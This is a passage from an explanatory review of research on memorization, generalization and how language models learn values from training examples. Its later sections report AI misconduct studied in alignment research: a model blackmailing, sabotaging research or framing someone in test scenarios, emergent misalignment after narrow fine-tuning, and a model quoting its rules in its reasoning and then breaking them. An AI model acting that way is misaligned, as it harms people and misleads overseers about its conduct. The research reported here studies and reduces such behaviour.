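They attribute this pattern to how fast networks memorize. According to a formula they fitted to their results, a network needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorize it if the data would fill half the network's capacity, but only about 37 if it would fill a tenth. Larger networks also generalize faster, but size speeds up generalization less than it speeds up memorization. A small network therefore finds the rule before it could finish memorizing, while a large one finds the rule only after it has memorized the data.

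Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal was a good guide to the size at which consistent grokking began, which was typically about a third smaller. Song and Ye also predicted that no network would grok in every run for primes above about 168. No network size they tried grokked in every run at 193, 197 or 199, but they found five exceptions at smaller primes above the predicted limit.

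Their experiments also show that weight decay doesn't fully explain grokking. Without weight decay, they still found consistent delays for at least two of the six primes they tested.

### Does generalization wait until memory is full?

When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real text, predictions of new text began to improve only once the training set contained more information than the model could hold. Predictions got worse as the amount of data approached that limit and then improved rapidly, a pattern known as *double descent*. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model generalizes because it can no longer store each text separately and has to share information between texts. Karpathy makes a very similar argument about people.

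Song and Ye's medium-sized networks are a counterexample, because they generalized while they still had unused capacity. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) also reports that generalization can come before memorization is complete. The models received two short strings of DNA letters and had to fill in a table of 36 scores for aligning them. Each correct answer also included four random bits. The models could work out the table from a rule but had to memorize the bits. With large training sets, they learned to produce the whole table before they had memorized the four bits.

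Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tested the order of learning with an artificial language of 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of classes A to E, in that order, and a word from class U at the beginning or the end. This allows 2 million sentences, and the models trained on half of them. A model that knows the grammar but not which sentences it trained on needs log₂(2,000,000), or about 20.9, bits to encode a sentence. Knowing exactly which sentences were in the training set would reduce this to 19.9 bits, so memorization can save only one bit per sentence.

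Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes. At first, the number of bits fell equally for training sentences and new ones until both were near 20.9, so all three generalized from the start. The smallest model stayed near that level. The two larger ones later fell below it on training sentences, which only memorization can explain, and got steadily worse on new sentences. The largest model worsened the most and eventually gave nearly all training sentences a higher probability than new ones that were just as grammatical.

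In another experiment, Wang and colleagues examined how a model represented two classes of words, M and P. Words from class N always followed M words, and words from class Q always followed P words. They gave the model artificial words whose starting vectors lay between the average M word and the average P word. Early in training, the model predicted an N word after vectors near the M average and a Q word after those near the P average. Late in training, memorization had damaged the general category in the largest model, which still did well with real M words but gave N words little probability even after the M average itself.

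Large capacity did harm in this case, but the conditions favoured overfitting. The models were trained without weight decay or dropout, and in the sentence experiment they went through the same million sentences 128 times. By contrast, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model made only 1.2 passes over its pretraining mix, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The risk of overfitting may be greater when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly on a small set of examples, including examples of good conduct.

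The disagreement is partly about what "begin" means. Morris and colleagues mainly compared models after long training on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues tracked each model during training. A model with plenty of capacity and a small dataset could generalize early, overfit later, and by the end of training look as if it had never generalized. So Morris and colleagues' results are good evidence that having more data than capacity protects generalization, but not that a model must fill its capacity before it can generalize.

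### Increasing the pressure to memorize

If memorization crowded out generalization, more of it should make a model worse on new cases. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tested this by changing the training objective. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. The usual objective penalizes the model for giving the correct token a low probability. Zhang and Emami added a sharpened objective, which divides the scores by 0.1 before converting them. This magnifies the differences between scores, so the penalty is large unless the correct token is clearly ahead. They combined the two as

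L = (1 − α) × L(standard) + α × L(sharpened)

where L is the quantity that training reduces and α runs from 0 to 1. A higher α puts more pressure on the model to reproduce its training text exactly.

They used six models and five question-answering benchmarks. They put 50 questions and answers from each benchmark into the training data and kept 950 others out. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on the included questions by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points across all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The increase was generally greater for larger models. Accuracy on the excluded questions hardly changed. For example, the smallest model went from 43.6 to 43.1 percent on the excluded science questions.

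Since only α differed between versions of the same model, this is fairly direct evidence that a model can memorize more without generalizing less. But the questions it memorized were a tiny part of its training data, and even at α = 0 it memorized as much as it would in ordinary training, so the experiment can't show whether memorizing less would help. One drawback of the extra pressure was that it made the models' answers to the same prompt more alike.

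As α rose, the difference in prediction error between unseen and seen text shrank from 5.70 to 0.58. Zhang and Emami take this as a sign of stronger memorization, but memorizing the seen text should widen the difference, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Which passages training overwrites

Ordinary training also causes forgetting, because an update that improves the prediction of one text can worsen the prediction of another. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They selected passages that a finished model could recite and others that it couldn't. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. They then simulated a training step at many points in training and calculated how much the passage, the other training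 data and weight decay each improved or worsened the model's prediction of that passage.

Updates from other texts and weight decay both tended to make the model steadily forget memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, mostly by undoing what its lower layers had stored. Repetition apparently kept these passages in memory by storing them again. Memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer met little of this interference, which may be why they did not need repetition. The forgetting was weaker in larger models.

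Eichin and colleagues chose the rare passages in this sample from those the finished model could recite, so the sample left out any that the model had forgotten. But equally rare passages that the model had not memorized also met little interference. The main difference was that a training step on one of these passages improved the model's prediction of it less. This suggests that a model usually fails to recite a rare passage because it never stored the passage well, not because later training erased it.

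Most of the memorization happened early. By step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized passages. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time, so memorization and generalization developed together.

Eichin and colleagues could also remove the memorized passages afterwards by setting a very small share of the model's parameters to zero. The model could no longer recite those passages, but its predictions of the comparison passages hardly changed. They tested only 32 passages of each type and did not establish how the change affected the model's other abilities.

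## Why rare cases have to be remembered

The memorized passages that Eichin and colleagues removed seem to have been of little use to the model. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that other memories are essential. He treats data as a mixture of many groups. Photographs of birds, for example, can be grouped by species and by whether the bird is seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few groups are common, but a *long tail* of rare groups together makes up a sizeable share of the data. A learner will see only one example from some of these rare groups. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label, the learner can classify the rest of the group only by remembering that example.

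### The value of a single example

Feldman measures how far a learning procedure memorizes the label of a training example by comparing two probabilities:

memorization = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so the same data can produce different networks. Suppose 95 of 100 networks label a photograph correctly when it is in their training data, but only 20 of 100 do when it is removed. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The score measures only labeling, so a photograph can have a high score even if the networks can't reproduce it.

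Now suppose a learner has 10,000 training examples, and that a tenth of all cases come from 1,000 rare groups, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that a given rare group appears exactly once in the training data is

10,000 × (1/10,000) × (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.368

About 368 of the groups therefore appear exactly once, and they account for about 3.7 percent (368/10,000) of future cases. A learner that remembers each single example and gives its label to the whole group gets these cases right, while one that doesn't fit single examples has to guess. With ten equally likely labels, guessing gets nine-tenths of these cases wrong, which adds 3.3 percentage points to the error rate. About 368 other groups don't appear at all, and every learner has to guess on those.

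The learner can't memorize only the useful examples, because it can't identify them. Suppose another tenth of all cases are oddities of ten million kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. About 1,000 of the training examples would be oddities, nearly all of them the only one of their kind. Memorizing all 1,000 would help with only 0.001 percent of future cases. But the learner now has about 1,368 examples that are each alone in their group, and it can't identify the 368 that belong to groups likely to come up again. To benefit from those 368, it has to memorize all 1,368. Feldman uses this argument to explain why the most accurate networks also fit outliers and some mislabelled examples.

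His theorem states the cost of not doing so. A learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

τ × (number of single examples it doesn't fit)

where τ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared once. In the first example τ is 1/10,000, and with the oddities it falls to about 0.27/10,000. Feldman also calculates the cost for a standard long-tailed distribution in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17 percent of the examples are alone in their group. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15 percent.

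The argument requires groups whose frequency is close to one divided by the number of examples. With 100,000 examples instead of 10,000, the learner in the first example would probably see none of the 1,000 rare groups exactly once, so it would not need to memorize single examples. In long-tailed data, however, a larger sample also includes groups that were too rare to appear in the smaller one.

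The learner must also be unable to work out the label from other groups. In the sorting task, a learner with the rule "go by the first bit" would gain nothing by memorizing 001 or 111. Feldman's argument is about cases that no available rule predicts, such as an irregular plural or perhaps a rare moral exception.

Finally, fitting one example has to change the learner's predictions for other examples in the same group. Feldman shows that this happens in nearest-neighbour methods and some linear classifiers, and expects it in neural networks. A stored example helps with new cases only if the learner treats the old and new cases as alike in some respect, so the learner in Feldman's model abstracts from what it has memorized without having to forget it, much as Nosofsky's exemplar model does.

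Limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for populations with less data. Feldman compares two populations that each contain 5,000 groups, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Halving the learner's ability to memorize adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error rate in the first population and 3.5 in the second. He suggests this explains why private training, which limits what a model can retain about any individual, reduces accuracy most for small groups.

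### Removing memorized images

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training images. About 1,400 networks trained on any given image and about 600 did not, so comparing the two groups gave an estimate of memorization for every image at once. Measuring memorization directly would mean retraining a network many times without each image, which takes millions of runs even for a dataset of 50,000.

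About 32 percent of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Some were unusual but correctly labelled, while others were outliers or had the wrong label. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of them from the training set, accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. The memorized images were more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled. But removing an image also removes whatever it contributed to the general pattern, so this comparison can't show that fitting its label helped.

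In a second, more specific test, they looked for memorized training images that raised a network's chance of correctly classifying a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 percent of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had so large an effect. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. Feldman's theory predicts such pairs, which would not be predicted if memorization only absorbed noise.

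Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many examples of each digit and little variety among them. This also fits the theory, since such data contain almost no rare cases.

### Remembering details that turn out not to matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that in some tasks, a learner loses accuracy if it keeps only the labels and important features of rare examples.

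In one of their tasks, each example is a long string of bits, and the learner has to say which group it belongs to. Every group fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. A group might always have a 1 in the third position and a 0 in the sixth. A learner with only one string from the group can't tell which positions are fixed, but it can recognize new members because they tend to match the stored string at slightly more positions than strings from other groups do. Because the difference is so small, the learner has to compare as many positions as possible. Each bit it drops makes a mistake more likely, even though most of the bits it keeps are random and have nothing to do with the group.

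In another task, each group has its own hidden string of bits. The learner sees the beginning of the string, with some bits flipped by noise, and has to predict the next bit. A new case can stop at any point, so the learner may later need any bit of a stored example. It also has to store the flipped bits, because it can't tell them from the correct ones.

Brown and colleagues proved that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy on the second task must encode nearly all the information in a sizeable share of its training examples. For the first task, they proved that such a learner must encode a fixed fraction of all the information in the data, and they conjecture that the stronger result holds there too. These theorems apply to every learning method, not only to neural networks. In an experiment on artificial data like that of the first task, they trained simple classifiers and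 reconstructed the single examples by querying the classifiers, recovering more than 97 percent of the bits on average.

This makes the information bottleneck hard for a learner to apply. The bottleneck rewards dropping irrelevant bits, but a learner that has seen only one example of a group doesn't know which bits are irrelevant. With more examples, it can find out by seeing which bits stay the same and which vary. Brown and colleagues show that in some of their tasks, the model needed becomes far smaller as the data grow. The learner can then forget the irrelevant details because it has already found the pattern.

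The proofs assume that many groups appear only once, that the number of examples roughly matches the number of groups, and that the groups are independent. Real text and images plausibly meet the first assumption, since they contain many rare kinds of cases, but they don't meet the last. For example, a model that has read thousands of biographies could learn that a telephone number says little about a person's career, and apply this to someone it reads about only once. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification for language and images, and expect weaker results to hold without it.

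A language model may also lack the space to store so much of its training text. In that case the theorems would imply mistakes on rare cases rather than complete memorization.

### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied which rare cases a model gives up when space is short. They began with a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task depends on a number of features, and the network's width limits how many features it can hold. A feature's strength is the amount of error that the network makes on the task without it. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest value of

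frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose that a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare task 5 percent, and that the jth feature of each task has strength 1/j². The features then rank as follows.

| Width needed | Feature | Frequency × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, first | 0.95 |
| 2 | common task, second | 0.2375 |
| 3 | common task, third | 0.1056 |
| 4 | common task, fourth | 0.0594 |
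| 5 | rare task, first | 0.05 |
| 6 | common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 keeps only features of the common task, however much data it gets. A network of width 5 also keeps the most important feature of the rare task, but keeping the second most important needs a width of 10. The width-4 network could learn the rare task well if trained on it alone. It fails when trained on both because even the fourth most important feature of the common task reduces the total error more than any feature of the rare task.

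This happens because training repeatedly overwrites what a narrow network learns from rare examples. The network learns something from each batch of them, but updates from the common tasks erase it before the next batch arrives. A wider network soon learns all the features the common tasks require, so updates from those tasks become weak and leave the rare features in place. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missed examples together, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. The narrow networks improved after each batch but lost the improvement before the next, while the wide ones built on it.

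They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted. They gave each of a hundred random words a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to indicate whether the first of two words had the lower number. In the other, it had to give the word for the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task never appeared in training.

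The larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where the smaller ones failed, and they also succeeded on pairs they had not seen. On the addition task, only larger models trained on it often enough showed grokking. The model learned the comparison task less well when the same number of examples came in bunches up to 100 batches apart. Updates from ordinary text often disturbed the neurons most important for this task in the 20-million-parameter model, but hardly did so in the 1-billion-parameter model.

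Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization can support abstraction, because a model that retains rare examples for longer can combine them into a general rule. Their results show that retention helps, but not that the model retains particular examples. In the simple network, a feature that all examples of the task share survives between batches. The language models may likewise have kept an incomplete version of the rule. In either case, forgetting prevented the small models from learning the abstraction.

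Their results seem to conflict with those of Eichin and colleagues, who found that later training interfered little with rare passages. But Eichin and colleagues tested whether a model could recite individual passages, which may be stored differently from a task with many different examples. Both groups found that larger models forget less.

The results are also a problem for Karpathy's cognitive core if developers train it on ordinary data, because a small model would tend to lose rare skills as well as trivia. Developers could compensate by training on more examples of the skills they want, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than enlarging the model. The researchers tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and they present interference as one of several reasons why larger models do better.

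### When memorizing exceptions hides a bad rule

Memorization can also prevent a network from learning the right pattern. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) explains this with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose that in 90 of 100 training photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, and in the other ten the backgrounds are swapped. A network that classifies by background gets 90 right. If it memorizes the other ten, no training errors remain that would make it learn what a cow looks like. On new photographs where each animal is equally likely to stand on grass or sand, it gets only half right. The background is a *spurious cue*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

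Bayat and colleagues simulated this with artificial data in which the spurious cue was easier to learn than the true one. When the examples had no individual details, the network couldn't memorize the exceptions. It first relied on the spurious cue, but training on its remaining errors led it to the true one, and it generalized well. When they added random details that made each example unique, the network used these to memorize the exceptions and never switched to the true cue. They also proved that, with enough data and a strong enough spurious cue, a linear classifier behaves in the same two ways. The classifier has perfect training accuracy in both cases, so training accuracy can't reveal the problem.

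The same weakness appears in more realistic data. Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. An ordinary network classified 97.3 percent of new pictures correctly, but only 72.6 percent in the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Bayat and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to examples a network gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. This raised accuracy in the worst group to 88.1 percent but lowered average accuracy to 90.4 percent. On a set of celebrity faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.2 to 90.5 percent. On a set of online comments, it rose by only about one percentage point when the researchers had no group labels to help them choose the best version of the network.

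The new method also reduced memorization of the unusual pictures, but only indirectly. It makes those pictures count for more, which may lead the network to learn what the birds look like, leaving it less to memorize. The artificial data are better evidence that memorization itself does harm, because there the researchers changed only whether the network could memorize.

But making memorization harder isn't always an improvement. In another experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained a model to fit a curve to noisy points. When each point had faint individual details, the model learned the curve and used the details to fit the noise, as in benign overfitting. When the details were ten times stronger, it relied on them too much and learned only part of the curve. Without these details, it had to bend the curve to pass through every noisy point, and it failed badly on new points.

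Feldman's argument and the cow example concern different kinds of exception. Feldman's argument applies when nothing else in the data predicts a rare case's label and similar cases will come up again. A cow on sand is also rare, but its label follows from a feature it shares with every other cow, so memorizing the photograph lets the network avoid learning that feature. The harm also depends on how common such exceptions become. Feldman assumes that future cases come in the same proportions as the training data. If only a tenth of new photographs broke the pattern, the network that relied on the background would still get 90 percent right.

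*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, criticizes current theories for grouping mislabelled examples with valid but unusual ones. Memorizing the unusual examples can make a model fairer to small groups, while memorizing errors mainly makes it less reliable. A learner in Feldman's model can't tell the two apart when each appears only once, but real examples may contain more clues. Li and colleagues describe a proposal to check whether several independently trained models agree about an example, since they tend to agree more on valid rare cases than on outliers.

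Feldman's memorization score doesn't separate useful memories from harmful ones. Pictures of a unique bird and a cow on sand can both score high, because a network is likely to get either one wrong unless it trained on that picture. A more informative test would be to stop a network from memorizing such exceptions and see whether it then learns a rule that covers them. Bayat and colleagues' network learned such a rule with the artificial data, but no network could learn one for a case whose label can't be predicted from the rest.

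## Whether models learn a value or the surface of its examples

The network that told cows from camels by their backgrounds had ten photographs that broke the pattern, but examples of good conduct may include no such exceptions. If an assistant is both honest and formal in every training example, the examples can't show whether its developers wanted honesty, formality or both. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), this is a general problem with fine-tuning, because the updates can't separate the features that made a task learnable from those that accompanied it. The paper gives the same explanation for emergent misalignment, the broad bad conduct that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. What a model carries over to new cases then depends on which features it tends to learn, which might change with its capacity.

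### Separating a value from a superficial feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn the value behind a person's choices or a surface feature that happened to accompany it. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and by coincidence all these doctors practise family medicine. An AI assistant that has understood the patient's choices would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned only the surface feature would recommend family doctors.

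In the benchmark, a fictional user chooses between two AI tools, each combining a value with a superficial feature. Six of the values are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and avoiding harm, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. The features come in opposite pairs, such as formal and informal address. Ashkinaze and colleagues had a language model propose pairs, then kept twenty that human raters considered shallow, widely applicable and neutral.

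In one item, the user needs a tool to review legal contracts. One tool avoids harming people and adapts to its user, while the other corrects its past errors and always works the same way. In the examples, the user always chooses the tool that avoids harm and adapts. The test question then swaps the features.

| | Tool that avoids harm | Tool that corrects past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | adapts to the user (always chosen) | always works in the same way |
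| Test question | always works in the same way | adapts to the user |

A model that has learned the value predicts that the user will choose the tool that avoids harm, and one that has learned the feature predicts the tool that adapts. The score is the proportion of predictions that match the value, so guessing would score 0.5.

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave nine models 12,000 such questions each, with 5, 20 or 40 examples in the prompt. The average score was 0.30, so the models followed the superficial feature in about 70 percent of cases. Every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of examples made almost no difference. Models did best on tradition, at 0.51, and worst on fidelity and self-improvement.

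Explicit instructions to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. When told which values the options represented, the models could match them accurately. They seem to have had trouble working out which value lay behind the user's choices.

### When following the surface is reasonable

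A model can score low without making a mistake, because the value and the feature predict the user's choices equally well and the examples give no reason to prefer the value. Someone who has chosen an adaptive tool forty times may simply like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept this, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the scores themselves. In one of their checks, human participants predicted the user's choice correctly in 91 percent of trials, but they already knew which value the user preferred, so the check doesn't show how people would do on the test itself. The score of 0.33 is harder to justify, because the models had been told to look for a value.

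The models had all the examples in their context windows, so forgetting can't explain the scores. Each tool in the test question matches the user's earlier choices in one respect and differs from them in the other. As in Nosofsky's exemplar model, the prediction depends on which difference counts for more. The results don't show what a model would store in its weights if it were trained on such examples. The models were also predicting someone else's choices rather than acting on a value themselves. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

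Models don't always rely on superficial features, even when they learn from examples in a prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. Both versions usually classified reviews by sentiment rather than by length or final punctuation mark. With pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use shallow cues, such as whether the same words appeared in both, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. The instruction-trained version also kept classifying reviews by sentiment when instructions or unambiguous examples indicated that it should use punctuation. A model's earlier training therefore strongly affects how it interprets ambiguous examples.

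### Ambiguous examples in the weights

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn from ambiguous examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The models first went through *midtraining*, which continues pretraining with documents chosen to influence how a model will later behave. Some trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year and never mentions price. Others trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew, and control models trained on unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favored was also the cheapest.

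The documents largely determined what the models learned from these examples. In new cases where the two rules disagreed, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on documents about the charter followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The same model trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model that had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and related matters now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, even though the new examples totaled well under 200,000 tokens.

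They see this as a sign that midtraining is fragile, but the model may also have found the rule that best fitted its examples. "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192, while the charter fits only 8,028. To keep following the charter, the model would have had to memorize the other 164 as exceptions. Memorizing exceptions preserved a bad rule in the cow example, but here it would have preserved the intended one. This explanation is incomplete, because the midtraining still lost most of its effect when a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured the cheapest crew, so that neither rule fitted them all.

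Another experiment tested whether models could apply principles missing from their examples. This time, Baines and colleagues made all the fine-tuning examples follow the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. In cases that depended on the other two, the 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 53 percent of the time if it had read the documents and 19 percent if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. Reading about a principle helped, but much less than seeing examples of it. Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple invented world, and AI companies may have more effective methods.

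### Giving reasons with the examples

An explanation can make an example less ambiguous by identifying the feature that matters. In the sorting task, "011 goes in pile 0 because its first bit is 0" leaves much less to guess than "011 goes in pile 0". Anthropic researchers tested how much reasons help in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They put the model in invented situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 percent of cases on average.

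Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down similar temptations reduced the model's rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. The researchers then produced examples in which the AI also refused but discussed its ethics and values more. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

A set of only 3 million tokens worked equally well, although its examples looked quite different from the tests. In the examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Since the AI in the examples never faced temptation itself, the model can't have improved just by copying how an AI had acted in similar scenes.

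The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases. The rewriting could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

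Principles alone seem less effective. Baines and colleagues gave a 12-billion-parameter model documents about the charter and then the ambiguous examples. The model followed the charter in 65 percent of test cases when the documents included worked examples and 37 percent when they only described the rules, compared with 22 percent for the control model. Adding a phrase to the fine-tuning answers that said the choice followed the charter, without explaining how, had no strong effect. Kutasov and colleagues also judge that principles and demonstrations work best together.

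The two groups got different results when they added *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In the experiments at Anthropic, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through this stage. In the trading world, a model that had read about the charter and answered without writing out its reasoning followed it only about 8 percentage points more often than the control after this stage. The tasks may explain the difference, because Anthropic rewarded harmless conduct, while the trading tasks rewarded choices that fitted either rule. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, also report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits led to broad improvements, which extended beyond the subjects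 used in training.

### What a model's recall of its examples shows

Models store some of the examples that shape their conduct. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models can reproduce close paraphrases of their *post-training* data, which developers use after pretraining to improve a model's conduct and skills. For instance, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data with the same answer and nearly the same solution, but with different wrong options. The two versions scored about 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual memorization threshold of 0.9, but 0.986 for similarity of meaning. The paper estimates that matching characters would undercount such cases at least tenfold.

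They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning could reproduce some of its training questions word for word. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. A new model they trained on data reproduced by OLMo 2 did about as well on most tests as one trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following instructions.

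These findings provide little evidence about values, because Barbero and colleagues count mathematics and reasoning as "alignment data", and most of the examples they show are mathematical. A paraphrase is also weaker evidence of memorization than an exact copy, since a model that has learned what such questions look like might produce a close match by generalizing. The models were more likely to reproduce examples that resembled others in their training data, which could be an effect of repetition or of learning a general pattern.

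Even clear recall of its examples wouldn't show that a model had learned only their surface. The addition models that Du and colleagues studied could reproduce memorized wrong answers and still add new numbers correctly. A model might likewise remember a conversation about honesty and have learned to be honest.

Recall may be more informative when it is unusually strong. *TRAP* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which models had to give the number matched to a person's name and identifier. When the numbers followed an easy rule, the model found it within a few passes through the data and had memorized almost nothing by the time it predicted new cases best. When it couldn't find a rule, it memorized the numbers. Strong recall of value examples could therefore mean that a model hasn't found what they have in common. It could also mean only that training went on too long, because *TRAP*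 reports that models memorize more if training continues after their predictions on new cases have peaked.

Recall of a principle can be just as misleading. Baines and colleagues questioned the model that followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the one that followed it 13 percent of the time. The two recalled the clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. They differed only when assigning crews. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

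By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that among their experimental models, those that recalled more facts from the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But these models differed in which documents they had read and how many, so better documents could have improved both recall and conduct. When Baines and colleagues kept the documents the same and changed only the later examples, recall and conduct did not change together. A test of what a model knows about its principles can therefore miss a change in how it acts.

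### How one value affects others

Training a model on examples of one value can change how it acts on values the examples don't target. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this for 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four models on 49 of the values, one value per copy. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

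Suppose a is how often a model acts on some value before training, and a′ is how often it does so after training on another value. If a′ is at least as large as a, the transfer from one value to the other is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a)

and if a′ is smaller, it is

(a′ − a)/a

For example, suppose a model considers third parties in 60 percent of scenarios before training on honesty and 80 percent after. Training has closed half the gap to 100 percent, so the transfer is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the figure instead falls to 30 percent, the transfer is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5.

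Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these transfers before training. They first compared written descriptions of the values, assuming that training on one value would most affect values with similar descriptions. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was only 0.05. Comparing examples of conduct that supported or opposed each value worked considerably better. The best method compared activations inside the model. For each value, they subtracted the model's average activations for opposing responses from its average activations for supporting responses. The similarity between the results for two values predicted the transfer between them with a correlation of 0.45. A perfect method of this kind could reach about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other.

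So developers can't tell from the wording of a value what else training on it will change. But the results don't show that models learn the value itself, because responses that support related values may also share a tone or style, and the activations could reflect that as well as the value. A correlation of 0.45 also leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The method was also useful for sets of values. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a response that violated one of those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models returned more reliably if the six values had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions didn't significantly predict whether models returned.

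### Whether capacity makes a difference

A fourfold increase in a model's size seems to do little to change which values it treats as related. For each model, Liu and colleagues mapped how similar its activations were for every pair of values. When models shared a family and training method, the maps for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.93 with the maps for those with 30 or 32 billion. But the maps don't show how strongly training on one value affects another, or whether a model would learn a value rather than a superficial feature.

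The evidence on that choice is mixed. In tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the smaller model followed the value more often in three of five pairs, and the two scores in each pair differed by only 0.07 on average. Llama 3 scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, but the larger of two Gemini models scored higher than the smaller.

Size had the opposite effect in the trading world. Baines and colleagues' control models had never read about the charter, but after the ambiguous examples they still sometimes chose the crew it favoured over the cheapest one.

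| Size of control model | Choices that followed the charter |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 9–12% |
| 12 billion | 18–29% |
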